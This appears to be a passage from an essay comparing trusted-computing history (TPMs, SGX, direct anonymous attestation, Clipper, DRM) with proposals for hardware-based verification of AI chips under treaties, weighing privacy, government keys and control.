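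Intel had sold a general security feature that a film licensing scheme came to depend on, and it had promised disc owners nothing. People who use banking apps and government wallets face the same risk when a phone maker stops issuing certificates or updates. A service can reduce the harm by accepting some other proof, which film studios did not want to do.

An AI treaty might last twenty years, several times longer than a generation of chips. Chip makers also drop features to improve speed or cut costs, and inspectors might need those features most. The consumer version of SGX, for example, resisted the kind of memory attack used in 2025. A government that relies on a security feature would need two protections that disc owners lacked, a contract or law to keep the feature in production and a second supplier in case the first one stopped.

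### Privacy as an optional extra

Every TPM contains a unique key, which could identify its PC to everyone who asked for an attestation. Microsoft planned to avoid this by having PCs create fresh keys and letting outside companies certify them. It conceded that those companies could keep records linking the fresh keys to the machine. *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (2004), by Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen, describes a method that removes the need to trust such companies.

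1. The TPM picks a secret number. An issuer, such as the TPM's maker, confirms that the chip is genuine and signs the number without seeing it.
2. When a website asks, the PC gives a zero-knowledge proof that its TPM holds a signed secret. The site sees neither the secret nor the signature. Even if it compares records with the issuer, it can't tell which TPM answered.
3. If the site needs to recognise returning machines, the TPM also gives it a pseudonym. It takes a number derived from the site's name and raises it to the power of the secret.

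A small example of the third step uses remainders after division by 23. Site A's number is 2 and site B's is 3.

| | Pseudonym at site A | Pseudonym at site B |
|---|---|---|
| TPM with secret 6 | 2⁶ = 64, remainder 18 | 3⁶ = 729, remainder 16 |
| TPM with secret 7 | 2⁷ = 128, remainder 13 | 3⁷ = 2,187, remainder 2 |

Site A sees 18 whenever the first PC returns, so it can limit or ban that machine. If the numbers were hundreds of digits long, nobody could feasibly link the PC's 18 at one site to its 16 at the other. If the secret 6 leaked, site A could calculate 2⁶ itself and block pseudonym 18.

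The Trusted Computing Group adopted direct anonymous attestation for TPM 1.2 and a newer form of it for TPM 2.0, but few services asked for it, and the group later made it optional for PCs. Windows usually gets certificates for its attestation keys from a service that Microsoft runs, which is close to the arrangement the method was meant to replace. Intel used a related scheme, called EPID, more widely, including for SGX. Intel closed the service that checked those reports in April 2025, and the replacement gives each processor an ordinary certificate that can identify it. WebAuthn, the web standard for security keys, also included a version of the method but later dropped it.

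The mathematics of anonymous attestation worked, but the party that asks for an attestation gains nothing from the other side's anonymity, and in most of these systems that party chose the method. Apple's Private Access Tokens fared better because Apple wanted to advertise privacy and controls the phones that request the tokens. Website visitors depend on a company in that position choosing to protect their privacy.

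Regulators want to know which AI chip is reporting, so anonymous chips would be a flaw. The secrets worth protecting in AI oversight are the developer's weights and data and its users' private conversations. Developers are rich and can refuse to cooperate until a scheme protects their weights. Users take no part in that negotiation, so their privacy is the protection most likely to become optional.

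### A government key in the hardware

NVIDIA's security chief cited the Clipper chip in 2025 to argue against kill switches. The Clinton administration had announced Clipper in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while leaving the police a way to listen. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. The encryption algorithm was secret. Cryptographers, civil liberties groups and technology companies objected, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw that would let users keep the encryption and block the government's access. Few people bought the phones, and the scheme ended within a few years.

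Microsoft had this history in mind when it promoted Palladium. It said in 2003 that it planned no mandatory system for giving governments copies of keys and would never voluntarily add a back door.

The comparison with Clipper fits some controls on AI chips better than others. The stored Clipper keys could decrypt calls, so anyone who stole them could listen. An attestation key only signs reports, so a government that obtained one could forge evidence, which is serious, but could not use the key to read what the chip had processed. A remote off switch or a licence that a government must renew is much closer to Clipper, because someone far away holds a secret that controls what the owner can do with the machine, and a thief who stole it would gain the same power.

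Clipper also failed because buyers could choose other phones. Most countries that want advanced AI chips have no such choice, so the market is less likely to reject a chip with a government key. China is an exception, and has long been wary. In 2003 Anderson half-joked that a future US president might have a button to turn off all the PCs in China. China later banned foreign TPMs and developed its own security chip, Hengzhi, which doesn't follow the Trusted Computing Group's standard and has caused trouble installing Windows 11. A treaty that required both sides to trust American root keys would meet the same resistance.

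### Where the analogy breaks

DRM restricted millions of people in their homes to protect companies that sold films and music, while most proposals for AI oversight would restrict a few large firms or states to protect everyone else. This difference affects the engineering as well as the ethics. A film studio couldn't send inspectors to every living room, so the hardware alone had to resist tampering by its owner. An AI agreement could cover a limited number of large sites that inspectors could visit. It could also let the parties see the designs and negotiate the rules, whereas nobody negotiated with DVD buyers.

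Roger Needham, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Europe, defended trusted computing by pointing out that society sometimes wants to stop owners tampering with their own property, for example to keep a seller from winding back a car's odometer. Anderson, who recorded this defence, called it a "mildly charitable view" and replied that the actual plans served software and media companies at the user's expense. He had a point about Palladium, but a sealed counter on an AI chip that reports how many operations a training run used is very similar to an odometer. It records what the owner did and lets others act on the figure, without preventing the owner from using the chip.

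The analogy holds better for website checks. They restrain millions of device owners, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and the service that asks for the check sets the terms. But they also protect people other than the seller, including customers whose accounts a thief might empty and players who don't want to face cheaters, so they fall somewhere between DRM and the odometer. The case for each check depends on whether it looks for a danger, for example by requiring recent security patches, or for a business partner's approval, for example by requiring preinstalled Google software.

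AI oversight could also resemble DRM. Some people who want strict limits on AI would like every new advanced chip to run only approved software, as an iPhone does. Inspectors would then have much less need to account for each site's computing, because an unapproved training program would not start. But whoever approved the software would control far more than dangerous training runs, and a government could block other programs for unrelated reasons. Applying the same rule to home computers would create the arrangement Stallman feared in 2002, with a state in control instead of the film studios.

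### Can anything good rest on a TEE?

Some opponents reject even the limited version. For more than two decades they have watched companies enforce DRM with TEEs and defend business models with secure boot, and they conclude that nothing good can be built with these technologies. They expect people who sincerely want privacy to lose control of the system to agencies that want surveillance, because a few changes would turn a monitor that protects privacy into one that doesn't. Stallman is nearly as firm about trusted computing. He accepts that its supporters are often right about its benefits, but thinks those benefits are minor and available by other means.

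Defenders have answered since the early 2000s that a security chip is a tool like encryption, which protects criminals' files as well as everyone else's. On this view, whether a use is good depends on its purpose and the rules governing it. The hardware does have good uses. BitLocker protects the data on stolen laptops, and Private Processing gives WhatsApp's users more protection than an ordinary server would. Even Stallman wrote in 2015 that the TPM was then being used only for innocent purposes.

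His later postscript explains that good purposes are not enough, because the uses of the TPM changed and the owners of existing PCs could not stop software companies from asking for more. Microsoft promoted the chip as a defence against malware, and a game company now uses it to sort its customers. To prevent the same drift, an AI agreement would need a safeguard such as Aarne and Petrie's idea of requiring several approvers for any rule change.

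Verification is still possible for someone who refuses to rely on TEEs. Cankaya's network taps would need more inspectors and sealed rooms, but a rival state or a sceptical public would not have to trust a secret that a chip maker put in the hardware.
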